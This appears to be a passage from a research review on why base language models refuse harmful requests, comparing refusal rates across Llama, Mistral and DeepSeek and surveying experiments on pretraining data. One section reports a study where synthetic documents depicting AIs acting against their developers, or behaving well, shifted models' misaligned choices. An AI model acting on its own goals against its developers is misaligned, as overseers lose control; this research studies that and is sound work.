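### Llama

Llama is the only family with refusal counts from before and after ChatGPT's release, and the counts don't show a rise. Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests in the test by Du and colleagues. That test, like the LLaMA 1 test, used plain speaker labels and identified refusals by stock phrases. The rate was 47.5% on direct requests from GuidedBench, about the LLaMA 1 level.

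The requests and exact prompts may differ between these tests, so we can't conclude that Meta's base models have become less cautious. The figures are still hard to reconcile with web contamination as the main cause of refusals, because Llama 3.1's web data could include more than a year of ChatGPT output. Ordinary prediction is enough to explain the model's refusal rate.

### Mistral and DeepSeek

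Ministral 3 8B's 29.5% lies between the rates of the two older models, so ordinary prediction could account for it too. The older Mistral 7B v0.3 complied with at most 4% of harmful requests once its prompt contained two example refusals, so it had learned which requests people decline even if it didn't decline them by default. There is no sign of safety data in this family's pretraining, but that is weak evidence that there was none, because Mistral has published little about its data.

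We found no refusal rate for a DeepSeek base model. The samples from DeepSeek V3.1 Base include fluent chatbot boilerplate and a moralizing disclaimer in response to a harmless question about making money. The model's training data runs to July 2024 and must have included chatbot text, but we can't tell from the samples whether that text came from web pages or from a collection that DeepSeek added.

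### An experiment on text about AI

The models in all of these comparisons differ in many ways. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a controlled experiment on a related question, whether text about AI systems in a model's training data changes how it predicts an AI will behave. The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text and then on a 50-billion-token mid-training mix.

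For one version, the researchers removed text about AI. They used a blocklist to flag documents that discuss AI in general and documents that mention intelligent non-human characters in a negative way, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the mid-training data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. The pretraining share is surprisingly high for web text, and many of the flagged pages probably mention AI only in passing.

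Two other versions kept all the original text and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. In one set, an AI in a difficult situation takes a misaligned action, serving its own goals against the wishes of its developers or users. In the other, the AI behaves well and the text explains why.

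The researchers tested each base model by telling it that it was an AI assistant and giving it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. They averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios from articles but not those from textbooks, so that the researchers could see whether the effect carried over.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
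|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model only slightly preferred the aligned action. The documents about misbehaving AIs brought the model to chance level on the article scenarios and made no difference on the others. The documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect. Adding synthetic documents only in mid-training, the last tenth of base-model training, gave most of the benefit.

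These numbers measure choices in alignment scenarios, not refusals. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor, and the aligned choice is to follow the official specification. A model could pick the aligned action every time and still write a phishing email on request. The researchers likewise describe their documents as targeting risks such as deception and power-seeking, and standard safety data as dealing mostly with misuse.

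The experiment does support one step in the argument for ordinary prediction, that a base model can learn how an AI assistant behaves from descriptions of AIs, without transcripts to copy. DCLM's web text ends in 2022, so most of what the blocklist removed must have been fiction, journalism and research from before ChatGPT. If such text can change which action a model predicts an AI will take, news stories about chatbots that decline requests could plausibly teach a later model to predict refusals, though nobody has tested this.

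The researchers have released all four models. Giving them harmful requests would show whether text about AI affects refusals too, but their training data lacks ChatGPT-era web text, which would limit what the test could show about contamination.

### Experiments that add refusals

Maini and colleagues showed that refusal dialogues, together with other safety data, make a small base model much less likely to produce harmful completions. *Beyond Safe Data* found a similar effect from regular reflections on safety. Neither result shows how the timing of such data changes the effect, which matters because developers usually add instruction data late.

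Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the safety data starts. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three models switched from only safe text to a mix that included rewritten harmful pages and refusal dialogues, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth trained only on safe text.

The base models that switched after 20% or 60% of pretraining produced the fewest harmful completions under ordinary sampling, and the one trained only on safe text produced the most. A model trained on refusals only in the last 40% of pretraining can thus be safer than one trained on them throughout. This makes it more plausible that instruction data added late in training could shape a released base model, though the amounts here were much larger than in Olmo 3's mid-training.

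The safe-text result adds to the doubts about filtering as an explanation. Maini and colleagues had already found that filtering alone slightly raised compliance, but only after further training. The new comparison covers base models directly, and in it filtering alone did worse than filtering plus safety data. But its four schedules don't include a model trained on unfiltered text, so it can't show that filtering makes a model more compliant.

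Starting the safety data earlier also made models more willing to answer ordinary requests. Sam and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly in these models, using their activations. More exposure to refusals may teach a model when to refuse, rather than simply to refuse more often.

These experiments are limited evidence about commercial base models. They measure harmful completions and mix refusals with other safety data, and the variation they report under ordinary sampling seems to come from repeated sampling, not repeated pretraining runs. We found no experiment that adds or removes only chatbot transcripts and then counts refusals.

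OLMo is a partial substitute because its corpus contains some chatbot text from the web. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* found that the base checkpoint rarely refused. A direction that controls refusal was already present after supervised fine-tuning, but removing it at that stage reduced refusals much less than removing it at later checkpoints. If small amounts of web contamination were enough to make a base model refuse, the OLMo base model should have refused more often. The prompt may have hidden some of its tendency to refuse, as it did with Pythia.

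### Tracing refusals to training documents

The most direct evidence would identify the documents that taught a model to refuse. Researchers call this data attribution. Ideally, they would measure the influence of a document z on a refusal as

I(z) = log p(refusal | prompt, trained with z) − log p(refusal | prompt, trained without z)

Retraining a model once for every document is impractical, so attribution methods approximate this difference. They also need a numerical measure of refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which introduces one such method, uses the probability that a response opens with "I can't". The paper tests the method on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a chat model. In a labeled set of the model's answers to 11,000 prompts, about 88% of the refusals opened this way.

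Even so, the measure is rough. Given a prompt the model refuses and one it answers, the measure ranks the refused one higher about 76% of the time. It would probably do worse on a base model, which doesn't usually begin its refusals the same way. The labels may be more useful to others, since they distinguish four kinds of refusal and five kinds of compliance, including answers with a disclaimer. Counts of base-model refusals have lacked such categories.

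No published work appears to trace a base model's refusals to pretraining documents. The closest attempt is the commenter's search of the Pile, which found nothing like Pythia's refusal. A search for exact wording would miss the sources if the model had combined several ordinary ways of saying no, and only an attribution method could find them.

Outsiders can't try either approach on most of the families above, because the developers haven't released their corpora. Šekrst, who traced self-descriptions through the Pythia and OLMo 2 data, notes that such a trace applies only to one training pipeline. Every other family would need its own study of its corpora.

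### Boilerplate

A base model that produces boilerplate such as "As an AI language model" has almost certainly seen chatbot text in training. That phrase never occurs in the Pile, and a model is very unlikely to compose it word for word on its own. The chatbot text could have come from web pages, instruction data or pages that a chatbot rewrote, and the phrase alone isn't enough to tell which.

Exposure to the phrase isn't enough to make a model use it habitually, since stock denials didn't become more common during OLMo 2 1B's pretraining. Even the instruction-tuned version described a typical human day when Šekrst asked for its own diary. It produced AI-style content only when she asked it to write as a fictional AI, and then in 12 of 25 entries.

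Base models seem to work the same way. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that the Assistant character draws mainly on helpful, harmless human personas that the base model already has. DeepSeek V3.1 Base wrote its stock self-descriptions after prompts that named a chatbot. So base models learn the wording from chatbot text and use it when they predict that the speaker would.

A base model that names the wrong developer could have learned the name from pasted ChatGPT answers or from news articles. To help tell these sources apart, a test could ask the model who made a chatbot in several styles of document, such as a news report, a forum post and a chat. If the name came mostly from pasted answers, it should appear more often in the chat, in ChatGPT's own wording, than in the news report.
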